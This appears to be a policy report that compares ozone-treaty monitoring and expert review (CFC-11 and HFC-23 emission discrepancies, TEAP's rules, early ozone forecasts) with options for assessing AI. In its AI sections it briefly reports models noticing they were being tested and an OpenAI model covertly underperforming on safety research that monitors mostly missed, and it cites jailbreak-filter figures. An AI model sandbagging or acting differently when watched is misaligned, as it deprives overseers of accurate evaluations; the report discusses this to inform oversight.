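E is yearly emissions, B is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, dB/dt is the yearly change in that amount, and τ is the gas's lifetime. The term B/τ is the amount that breaks down each year. Emissions equal that loss when B is level and are smaller than it when B is falling.

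For CFC-11, each part per trillion near the ground corresponds to about 23,000 tonnes in the whole atmosphere. Around 2007 the concentration was about 246 ppt and was falling by about 2 ppt a year. In thousands of tonnes a year, that gives:

E ≈ −46 + 5,660/52 ≈ 63

By 2016 the concentration was about 230 ppt, but it was falling by only about 1 ppt a year.

E ≈ −23 + 5,290/52 ≈ 79

Emissions had therefore risen by about 16,000 tonnes a year, even though the concentration fell throughout. Anyone who looked only at the concentration would have seen the slow decline expected of a banned gas.

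The lifetime is the least certain of these numbers. If it were 60 years, the two results would drop to about 48,000 and 65,000 tonnes, and if it were 45 years, they would rise to about 80,000 and 95,000. The level of emissions is therefore quite uncertain, but the increase stays between 15,000 and 17,000 tonnes, so scientists could be confident that emissions had risen before they knew exactly how much CFC-11 was escaping.

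### How scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions

Old foam and refrigerators hold a lot of CFC-11 and leak it slowly, so emissions of 60,000 tonnes were not suspicious in themselves. But the leaks should shrink as that stock shrinks, and countries had reported almost no new production since 2006.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes since 2012, give or take 5,000. Besides the slower decline, they found that the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it, but warned that changes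 in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

To find where the CFC-11 came from, scientists needed stations closer to the source than the remote ones, so that they could measure polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used weather models to trace the path of the air that caused short spikes in CFC-11, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best explained the spikes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. Few regions had stations that could have detected the rest, so it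 could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

Evidence also came from investigators on the ground. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had told it they were using CFC-11. China stepped up inspections, and the parties asked their panels to investigate. By 2019 global emissions had dropped by about a quarter, roughly to their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China had fallen too.

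Nothing in the official reports had indicated this, and without air samples the parties might never have known. The episode also showed that monitoring was patchy. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) describes a white paper in which the Scientific Assessment Panel concluded that existing regional stations could not identify the sources of such emissions.

### The missing HFC-23

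A second discrepancy, involving HFC-23, has been much harder to resolve. Like other HFCs, HFC-23 does not damage the ozone layer, but it is an extremely strong greenhouse gas. Under the treaty, a kilogram of it counts as 14,800 kilograms of carbon dioxide. It is mostly a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is now used largely as a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Without controls, a plant generates one to four kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable".

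Scientists have two ways to estimate how much still escapes. They can add up what countries and firms report, which gives a bottom-up estimate, or infer emissions from the air, which gives a top-down one. The balance used for CFC-11 works here too. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, put the 2023 concentration at 36.8 ppt, up 0.97 ppt in a year. The Scientific Assessment Panel (2025) gives a lifetime of 228 years. Since one part per trillion of HFC-23 weighs about 12,400 tonnes, the result in thousands of tonnes is:

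E ≈ 12.0 + 456/228 ≈ 14.0

The panel's own figure, from a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes, is 14.2. The lifetime matters much less than it did for CFC-11, because nearly all the HFC-23 that people emit accumulates in the atmosphere. A satellite instrument has also measured almost the same rate of increase as the ground stations, so a faulty instrument is an unlikely explanation.

From 1995 to 2014, the two kinds of estimate differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. During part of that period, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, and the UN scheme that issued the credits verified the destruction. From 2015, a few developing countries reported destroying much more HFC-23, which should have sharply reduced total emissions, but measured emissions rose. Within four or five years, the gap between the estimates had grown to about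 15,000 tonnes a year.

The table compares the two kinds of estimate for 2023. The reported figures for Europe and Australia come from the climate treaty, and the others from the ozone treaty.

| Area | Inferred from the air (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 14,200 ± 700 | 959 |
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | Less than 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | Less than 10 for all of Japan |
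| Seven countries in north-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (in 2022) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

China stands out but accounts for only about 40% of the global gap. South Korea and rich European countries also emitted several times what they reported, though the amounts were small. Australia reported more emissions than the measurements suggest. A strength of the method is that it applies the same test to every country scientists can observe, so it can detect both underreporting and overreporting.

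The areas scientists can observe accounted for only 43% of global HFC-23 emissions. There are no recent estimates based on air measurements for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, which also generate HFC-23, and the Gosan station detects an unknown share of China's emissions.

The gap has two main possible explanations. Factories may have destroyed less HFC-23 than their governments reported, or a new or underestimated source may have appeared around 2015. The timing favors the first, since the gap opened just as the reported destruction increased. But factories are clearly destroying a good deal of HFC-23, because emissions are about half what they would be if factories released everything they generated. Montzka and colleagues did not choose between the explanations.

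They did rule out a third possibility, that the gap comes from refrigerants that form HFC-23 as they break down in the air. In 2024 the scientific panel thought this might produce up to 430 tonnes a year. Two laboratory teams then measured the key reaction by different methods and got nearly the same result, which cut the upper limit to 215 tonnes, far too little to explain the gap.

The parties first asked both panels about the gap at their 2023 meeting, in decision XXXV/7, and have asked again every year since. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* describes the gap as one of the more contentious items at the 2025 meeting, and EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says it took up more time in the negotiating groups than anything else. In *Decision XXXVII/2*, the parties requested further analysis of the gap and invited countries that make HCFC-22 to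 explain how they estimate their emissions, but only on a voluntary basis.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) includes new figures from the scientific panel. Countries reported 1,003 tonnes of by-product emissions for 2024. Other known sources, such as the manufacture of fluorinated plastics, brought the bottom-up total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. The top-down estimate was 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. The panels could not explain the difference of roughly 10,000 tonnes, which has the warming effect of nearly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide each year.

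The technology panel questioned whether the official data were complete. It could not be sure that all countries used the same methods, and could not fully explain why average emissions per plant varied so much between countries. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia had provided further information in response to the 2025 decision.

In November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share estimates derived from observations and any related analysis, and asked the scientists to keep working on the discrepancy, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Sharing remains voluntary. Good measurements have kept the subject on the agenda for four years in a row, but they have not explained the discrepancy or led to any requirement that countries open their factories to inspectors.

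Better emissions data can also undermine assumptions built into the treaty. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project that 3.6% will escape over the rest of the century. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery of the ozone layer*.

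### The stations behind the numbers

Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* quotes A. R. Ravishankara, an atmospheric chemist, as saying that the Protocol is in its "accountability phase". That phase depends on networks of monitoring stations. The AGAGE network has measured CFCs and similar gases continuously since 1978, and NOAA runs another network for these gases. WMO coordinates a separate network of more than 130 instruments in 55 countries that measure the ozone layer itself.

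This second network is aging as well as shrinking. Some of its instruments follow a design from the 1920s. Technicians have to check the network's instruments against reference instruments, every two years for one type and every five for the other. Ozone recovers so slowly that a small calibration error could hide the trend or create a false one. Dulguerov and colleagues warn that the closure of a calibration center in Japan puts monitoring in its region at significant risk.

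The parties have spent five years preparing to expand the monitoring of controlled gases. They asked for a study of the gaps and costs in 2021, a map of possible sites in 2023, and an evaluation of the suitable ones in 2024. They also allowed an existing research fund to pay for such monitoring and asked the treaty's main fund for developing countries to consider a few pilot projects.

Funding is limited, though. TEAP's first estimate of that fund's needs for 2027–2029, which included regional monitoring, was between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In November the parties settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. Their talks on new stations, which also covered funding, data sharing and legal liability, failed at the same meeting.

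Part of the difficulty may be that a station's measurements can embarrass its host country or neighboring countries. The Gosan station has produced some of the most damaging evidence about China and has also shown that South Korea, its host, under-reports its own HFC-23 emissions. Governments that set up an AI monitoring body should expect similar reluctance, even from countries that support it in principle.

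### What AI assessors have instead

AI assessors have plenty of evidence, but little of it is independent of the companies they assess. The most familiar evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a benchmark, so a company that publishes a false score risks being caught. But questions can leak into training data, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it.

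Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models more thoroughly, sometimes before release, but in most countries they rely on the developers' cooperation. Developers also publish their own safety reports, but they choose the tests, run them and decide which results to include. AI incident databases draw on outside sources, mainly the press, but the number of recorded incidents rises with public attention and the number of users as well as with the danger. Like the size of the ozone hole, this count is a noisy measure of the underlying problem.

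Finally, some companies publish figures for training compute, while others leave outsiders to guess.

The UN AI Panel has already faced this dependence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warned about developers conducting many safety assessments of their own systems, but then based much of its account of AI's capabilities on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrected for this. The request is fair, but the panel could hardly have left such evidence out, because no other evidence exists for many questions.

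Testing a released model is AI assessors' closest equivalent to taking an air sample. But this method doesn't cover the models that companies use only internally, which may be the most capable ones. Although no one can recall a gas from the atmosphere, a company can also change or withdraw a model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replayed hacking scenario but remarked more often that they were being tested. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Ozone scientists have never had to allow for this problem, because a molecule of CFC-11 behaves the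 same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

### How much outsiders can learn from published data

Outsiders can still learn a good deal by analyzing what companies release. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models over several years. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

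Loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each of the N pieces of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown. The analysis gave governments an early sign of faster progress from people outside OpenAI, without a treaty or a power to demand documents.

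But METR started from numbers that OpenAI had chosen to publish. Outsiders could not repeat the measurement because the test text was OpenAI's own code, and they could not tell whether any models were missing. TEAP was in much the same position when it examined the countries' HFC-23 reports. An outside analyst can notice odd patterns in reported data and draw conclusions that the company did not, but needs a second source to discover what the company left out.

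Assessors have a partial second source for compute, because developers can estimate the compute needed to train a standard language model from its size and training data.

Compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Assessors can check this total against the hardware. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, each performing roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, and at that rate training would take about 69 days. If a company claimed to have trained such a model in the same time on a tenth of the chips, some part of the claim would be wrong.

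Outsiders can also roughly check the hardware. Chipmakers publish their sales, and the research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large data centers. These methods are the nearest AI equivalent to a top-down estimate. They work much better for the industry's total than for a single model, because a satellite image cannot show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Ozone scientists faced a similar limit with CFC-11, when remote stations could measure the world's emissions but not locate the source.

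### Whether compute or task length could be a yardstick

Compute is a well-defined quantity that assessors can add up and sometimes verify. This makes it useful for deciding which developers need closer attention, and EU law already uses a compute threshold this way. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods keep making any threshold outdated, and developers can improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each problem.

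Compute is comparable to the tonnage of an ozone-depleting gas. The parties can limit tonnage sensibly because they multiply each gas's tonnage by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), which reflects a known chain of reactions from the gas to the damage. AI assessors have no similar factor for converting a number of operations into expected harm.

Task length comes closer to what people want to know. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted the following curve.

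Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

AI models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Hours of human work are easier for an official to grasp than a loss or a benchmark score, and independent testers can measure the horizon of any model they can use. The horizon would be a good choice for an AI panel that wanted one number to track general progress. But it is expensive to keep measuring, because as models master tasks that take people a day, testers have to find tasks that take weeks and pay people to complete them for comparison. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen, since a model may do well on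 software problems with a clear right answer and much worse in a messy workplace.

A time horizon, like compute, does not indicate how much harm a model is likely to do. The harm also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how prepared its potential victims are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discusses attempts to connect these factors. One approach breaks a disaster into stages, such as the steps of a cyberattack, and estimates the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded.

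P(harm) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) …

Analysts can then update each probability as they get new results from benchmarks, tests or incidents. Nuclear engineers have used related methods since the 1970s, but they can usually list the ways a reactor might fail. General-purpose AI has too many possible uses for a complete list, and experts have to estimate many of the probabilities, which they find hard to judge. The EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but researchers do not agree on what qualifies.

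An AI equivalent of EESC, which would combine every source of danger into one reliable total, is therefore a long way off. An AI panel might be able to estimate particular risks, such as how much the best models help an inexperienced hacker each year. It would need to keep its method stable enough for readers to compare years, and retest older models whenever it changed the tests, much as ozone scientists recalibrate their instruments.

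In the HFC-23 work, the panels compared two estimates of the same quantity and published the gap, even though they could not explain it. An AI panel could do the same with safety tests by asking each developer for its results on a given test, having a government institute repeat the test on the same version of the model, and publishing both sets of results side by side. An institute could start now with released models. For internal models, it would need the developer's permission or a legal right of access, and even then it would have to allow for the possibility that the model had recognized the test.

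## How the technology panel uses industry experts

Scientists can work out from air samples how much of a chemical people are emitting, but not whether a strawberry grower or an aircraft maker could manage without it. Most of the people who know that work in industry. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) recruits them as volunteers and relies on rules, and on their disagreements with one another, to keep its advice honest.

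### Who sits on the panel and its committees

TEAP has 21 members. Five technical options committees work under it, each covering a group of uses. More than 150 volunteers serve in all, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The table draws on the Bulletin's account and on TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

| Committee | Members | One of its current questions |
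|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | About 40 | How to cut leaks over the life of equipment |
| Medical and chemicals | 39 | Why measured HFC-23 emissions exceed reported ones |
| Fire suppression | 17, plus two co-chairs | When the world's stock of halon 1301 will run out |
| Methyl bromide | 16 | Which exempt uses could switch to alternatives |
| Foams | At least 15 | How to replace the last HCFCs in insulation |

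The parties adopted the current rules in 2012, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. Governments nominate the members of TEAP, including the committees' co-chairs, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs appoint the other committee members. According to the secretariat's account in UN Earthwatch, governments can also propose people for these places, but the co-chairs accept them only if the committee needs their expertise.

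The panel's rules call for about half its members to come from developing countries but set no share for industry. In the early years, most participants came from companies that used the chemicals, such as makers of refrigerators or electronics. None of today's three co-chairs works for such a company. One is an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, one is a consultant and one is a professor of respiratory medicine.

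Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or a government. They meet without observers and write their reports by consensus, recording any minority views. TEAP can comment on a committee's report but must pass it to the parties unaltered, apart from agreed corrections. TEAP may not recommend policy.

### The conflict-of-interest rules

Under the technology panel's rules, a conflict of interest is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. The interests of a member's partner and dependents count too. A strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, and a job in the industry is not one by itself.

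Every member must declare jobs, shares, patents, consultancies and sources of funding each year, and report any important change within 30 days. The Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations on its *TEAP Members* page. Ashley Woodcock, a professor who sits on the committee that deals with inhalers, discloses a fee from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for an education session on "green inhalers". Ray Gluckman, a refrigeration consultant, lists governments and industry groups among his clients.

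Members may keep commercial secrets, but they must say that they are withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. In other cases, a committee can bar a member from decisions but let them join the discussion. A member excluded from both may still answer the committee's questions.

Enforcement depends largely on a member's colleagues. If TEAP cannot settle a dispute about a member by consultation, it needs a three-quarters majority to exclude that person from a piece of work. A member with a few loyal allies could therefore be hard to exclude, although anyone can read the member's declaration and complain.

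### A year's work

The committees report which substances industry can now do without, and warn the parties about shortages. Airliners, for example, still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Production for fire protection has ended, so airlines depend on recycled stock, which the fire committee expects to run out around 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft being built now will need halon 1301 for at least 50 years.

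The committees also check claims about technology. Canada asked the parties to approve a method of destroying unwanted chemicals with a steam plasma arc, and sent public and confidential data. The medical and chemicals committee found that the method destroyed more than 99.99% of each of four common refrigerants and foaming agents, which met the required standard. Canada mentioned tests on over 60 compounds but gave no data for several classes of them, so TEAP recommended approval only for concentrated CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. The parties approved the method for those in November 2026.

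TEAP has less influence over money than over technical questions. Before the November 2026 meeting, it lowered its estimate of what the treaty's fund for developing countries needed to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but the parties agreed to little more than half the lower figure. Donors had objected that the fund already held unspent money, and the United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist". TEAP replied that its instructions required it to calculate reductions from official baselines, not from what countries actually consumed. It also admitted that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 more developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment.

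### How Canada got its last methyl bromide

After a chemical's phase-out date, a country can ask for an exemption. For most chemicals the use must be "essential", and for the fumigant methyl bromide it must be "critical". A use is critical if losing the fumigant would significantly disrupt a market and growers have no feasible alternative, technically or economically. Canada's requests for its strawberry nurseries show how the procedure works.

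The nurseries, on Prince Edward Island, grow young plants known as runners. In 2024 the Canadian government nominated this use for 2025. A government that makes such a nomination must show that it has a research program to find and introduce alternatives.

The methyl bromide committee then reviewed the request and published its interim advice in TEAP's *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (May 2024). Canada and the other parties then had several months to respond before the yearly meeting. The committee recommends an amount, but only the parties can grant it.

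At that meeting, the parties allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025, minus any stocks it still had (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*). They had allowed 3.857 tonnes for 2024 (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/15*) and 5.261 tonnes for 2015. Canada had to apply the same tests when it licensed the growers, and report back by 1 February.

In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator canceled the use of methyl bromide to treat soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). TEAP received its last critical-use nomination that year and none in 2026. It estimates the world has phased out about 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide over 30 years. Because exemptions lasted only a year or so, growers had to keep explaining why they had not switched.

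### The fights over methyl bromide

The early requests were much larger and more bitterly disputed. In 2003 the parties could not agree on exemptions for 2005, mainly because the United States wanted so much, so they had to hold their first extraordinary meeting in March 2004. They allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes. By 2015 its exemption had fallen to 373.66 tonnes for strawberry fields and 3.24 tonnes for cured pork, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

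Some of the American grounds for exemption were hard for a committee of fumigation experts to judge because they depended on regulations. The US government's *List of Critical Uses* includes nurseries with clay soils or infestations of nematodes, tiny worms that attack roots. It also includes growers who could not use a rival fumigant, even where it might work well, because their township had reached a legal limit on it. When the parties agreed on the exemptions for 2015, they told TEAP to analyze how national and local rules affected each request.

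A much larger exemption remains for methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment. The parties created it in 1992 because they thought nothing else protected as well against pests. Countries reported making 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024. The committee says feasible alternatives exist for about 35% of such uses. If that share applies to the tonnage, alternatives could replace around 3,000 tonnes, about a thousand times the amount Canada had to justify for 2025. The committee has reported the alternatives repeatedly, but no one has to apply for a quarantine exemption, and users can keep using methyl bromide until the parties change the rule.

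### Why companies helped to tighten the treaty

The policy scholar Edward Parson thinks this technical work was central to the treaty's success. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2002, he argued that governments hesitate over uncertain science largely because they fear that acting will be expensive, so if cutting emissions proved cheap and easy, they could agree to deep cuts before the science was settled.

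Before the treaty, supporters of CFC cuts lacked the expertise to show that the cuts were feasible. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Both estimates drew on surveys and interviews of companies. Critics of the estimates lacked comparable knowledge to challenge the companies' claims.

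The 1987 Protocol changed what companies wanted from an assessment by requiring a 50% cut in CFCs. Firms that used CFCs now needed replacements quickly, and TEAP's working groups gave them access to more expertise than even the largest firm had. The groups worked on one use at a time, with protection from antitrust law. They repeatedly found that companies could cut further and faster than people had believed, and their estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Engineers then took the methods back to their own industries. Parson therefore thought a technology assessment, unlike a scientific one, should be judged partly by how much it changes what it assesses.

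The organizers took two precautions against biased advice. They excluded the CFC producers, which had a long record of obstruction, from the first assessment and admitted them only in 1990. They also chose members who understood the same technology but had different interests, such as sellers of competing substitutes and customers who would have to pay if the change came too fast. If one member exaggerated, another was likely to have the knowledge and the motive to expose it.

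Parson found that the method failed when companies thought they could block new limits, because they then did not take part seriously. It also failed when a finding could make or ruin a particular firm, because members withheld what they knew. The method may have come close to failing in the first way with methyl bromide, since a grower who could win another year's exemption had less reason to prove that an alternative worked.

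His account leaves unclear how much TEAP helped the firms find substitutes. They took part in TEAP because governments had already imposed limits, and many might have found substitutes anyway. But without TEAP, they would have had little reason to tell governments how easy it was.

### Interested members and overworked committees

Experts' differing interests offer less protection when a whole industry wants the same thing. The European Union is considering broad restrictions on PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that includes some refrigerants and halon substitutes. In July 2026 TEAP told the parties that the popular name "forever chemicals" was misleading for many of them, and argued for rules that distinguish between individual chemicals. When the EU questioned this, TEAP said it was always "policy neutral".

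TEAP had a sound technical reason to raise the subject, because aircraft makers will not commit to a halon substitute that might be banned, but chemical companies would welcome the same advice. Outsiders cannot attend the meetings or see the drafts, so they may struggle to tell whether the advice reflects the engineers' technical judgment or their employers' interests. External review would help, but TEAP's 1998 assessment, by 230 experts from 46 countries, had only internal review.

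The panel's interest in its own future is easier to see. When the parties asked it how to reorganize its committees, it consulted the committees, which mostly preferred to stay much as they were. The panel admitted to the United States that this might have introduced bias. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties decided in November 2026 to restructure the medical and chemicals committee and to have the methyl bromide and foams committees report only every two years unless something urgent comes up.

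Fewer reports and fewer in-person meetings may help committees that are short of time and people. TEAP says recruiting and keeping experts is becoming critical to its independence. The foams committee reports that members who come from richer countries or run their own companies find it especially hard to attend meetings. If only large firms can spare their staff, the committees will lose some of the rivalry that keeps their members honest.

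### What an AI technology panel would assess

An AI counterpart to TEAP would assess how well particular safeguards work, what they cost and which uses of AI governments could restrict without losing much of value. Companies already publish some of the necessary figures. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost of running it by 23.7%.

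A committee could repeat such a test on several companies' models and publish the range of results. It could assess a safeguard much as TEAP assessed the plasma arc, against a fixed standard, and approve it only for the uses the data covered. Unlike a process for destroying CFC-12, however, an AI safeguard has to withstand people who keep trying new jailbreaks, so its approval would need a short expiry date and regular retesting.

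The critical-use procedure could also work for AI. Suppose governments restricted models that are very good at finding weaknesses in software. A security firm could ask its government to nominate it for access. The committee would check whether a weaker model would be enough and whether the firm could keep the stronger one secure. Access would lapse after a year unless the firm applied again. Instead of reducing tonnage, governments could limit the number of users and what they were allowed to do.

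Parson's conditions suggest that preventing the theft of trained models would be a good first topic, because every developer needs to do it and few would lose customers by cooperating. Comparing the training methods behind each company's best model would be a poor choice, because companies compete on those methods.

### What companies would gain or lose

Chemical makers could sell other products in place of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support controls while it was developing substitutes. A frontier AI laboratory, one of the few companies that build the most capable models, has no obvious substitute to sell if a government tells it not to release its best model.

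The comparison seems to work better for AI's customers. A manufacturer that used CFCs only needed something that would cool a refrigerator or clean a circuit board. Likewise, a bank would probably accept a safer model that did the same work at a similar price. Safeguards that leave a model useful are therefore a kind of substitute, and customers could help a panel judge them. This reasoning fails when the danger comes from the capability itself. If the most useful model for a biologist is also the most useful one for someone making a weapon, restricting it takes away part of what the biologist is paying for.

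Secrecy is another obstacle. Pouget and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could influence what AI companies chose to share. They also noted in 2024 that the process behind the International AI Safety Report had no way of using proprietary data. Only a few companies build frontier models, so finding a safeguard inadequate could hurt an identifiable firm. TEAP's members shared least in that situation.

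Yet AI companies share some of their safety work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. That October, Anthropic released the code of Petri, a tool that probes models for bad behavior, and OpenAI released models that other developers can use to filter harmful content. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had covertly done poor safety work, which was more awkward for the company than the earlier releases and more useful to its rivals. These examples show that a company can reveal a good deal about safety without giving away how it trains its models. They do not show that companies would answer a committee's questions, because the companies chose what to publish.

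Regulation would give AI companies a stronger reason to cooperate. Companies first came to TEAP because of the 1987 limits, and the EU's AI Act may now have a similar effect. Companies that must reduce serious risks or face fines have an interest in learning what regulators will accept as adequate, and in making sure their rivals face the same standard.

### Trusted intermediaries and seconded staff

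A trusted intermediary could collect information that companies will not show one another. Each company would submit test results, costs and details of its safeguards, and the intermediary would publish ranges and general findings without naming the source of each figure. TEAP's review of Canada's confidential data is a small precedent. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already tests companies' models, could do this. But it would need legal powers or binding contracts, because a company that could stop cooperating at any time would have some influence over what the intermediary publishes.

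Companies could also second engineers to the panel for a year or so. These engineers would know which safeguards fail in practice and which cost estimates are inflated. But TEAP's rules would need some changes. An engineer bound to protect an employer's secrets would have to leave the room whenever those secrets were relevant, which might be most of the time. Many laboratory employees also own shares in their company, and a strict new rule could greatly reduce the value of those shares.

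The panel could let engineers seconded from AI laboratories explain the technology and answer questions while others wrote the findings. The writers could include security specialists, government testers, academics and engineers from companies that buy AI models. The panel would then use the laboratories' knowledge without letting them control the findings, but the writers would have to know enough to notice a misleading answer. For the newest models, the only people who know enough may work for a rival laboratory.

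## What the ozone assessments got wrong and how fast they corrected it

Ozone scientists failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole, but they explained it within about three years of its discovery. They have also had to push back the date by which they expect the ozone layer to recover, and some of the errors behind the earlier dates lasted for decades.

### Early forecasts of ozone loss

Before the Montreal Protocol, the US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if industry kept releasing CFCs at about 1970s rates.

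| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the rates of the relevant reactions. In 1977 they found that nitric oxide (NO) reacts with the hydroperoxyl radical (HO₂) far faster than the models had assumed. This reaction makes hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, a compound that does not attack ozone.

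HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

More free chlorine destroys more ozone, so the estimate of ozone loss more than doubled. It fell again after later measurements showed that other reactions remove hydroxyl faster than expected.

Anyone who followed only the headline figures would have concluded in 1979 that the problem had doubled and in 1984 that it had nearly gone away. The Academy's 1976 report also gave a range of 2–20%, which was a better guide because all three later estimates fell within it. But the range covered only uncertainty about the reactions the models included.

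### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. This is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone thinning from three millimeters to two. The Academy had most recently forecast a worldwide loss of 2–4%, many decades in the future.

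The models could not produce such a loss because they included only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which hardly react with each other as gases. In the Antarctic winter they react quickly on the surfaces of cloud particles.

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). The simple cycle that destroys ozone elsewhere needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere. There, two ClO molecules can pair up instead, and sunlight then frees their chlorine to destroy more ozone.

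ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed in 1986 that reactions on cloud particles caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In August and September 1987, scientists flew instruments into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose.

*Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the major international assessment of the time, came too early to explain the Antarctic loss. It briefly noted the loss as a subject for further analysis, and its forecasts still came from models without the cloud reactions. In March 1988, 34 months after Farman's paper, a special group of scientists called the Ozone Trends Panel announced that human-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the hole. The 1989 assessment, the first under the Protocol, confirmed this explanation and warned that models without surface reactions could underestimate future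 losses.

### How the Trends Panel checked its data

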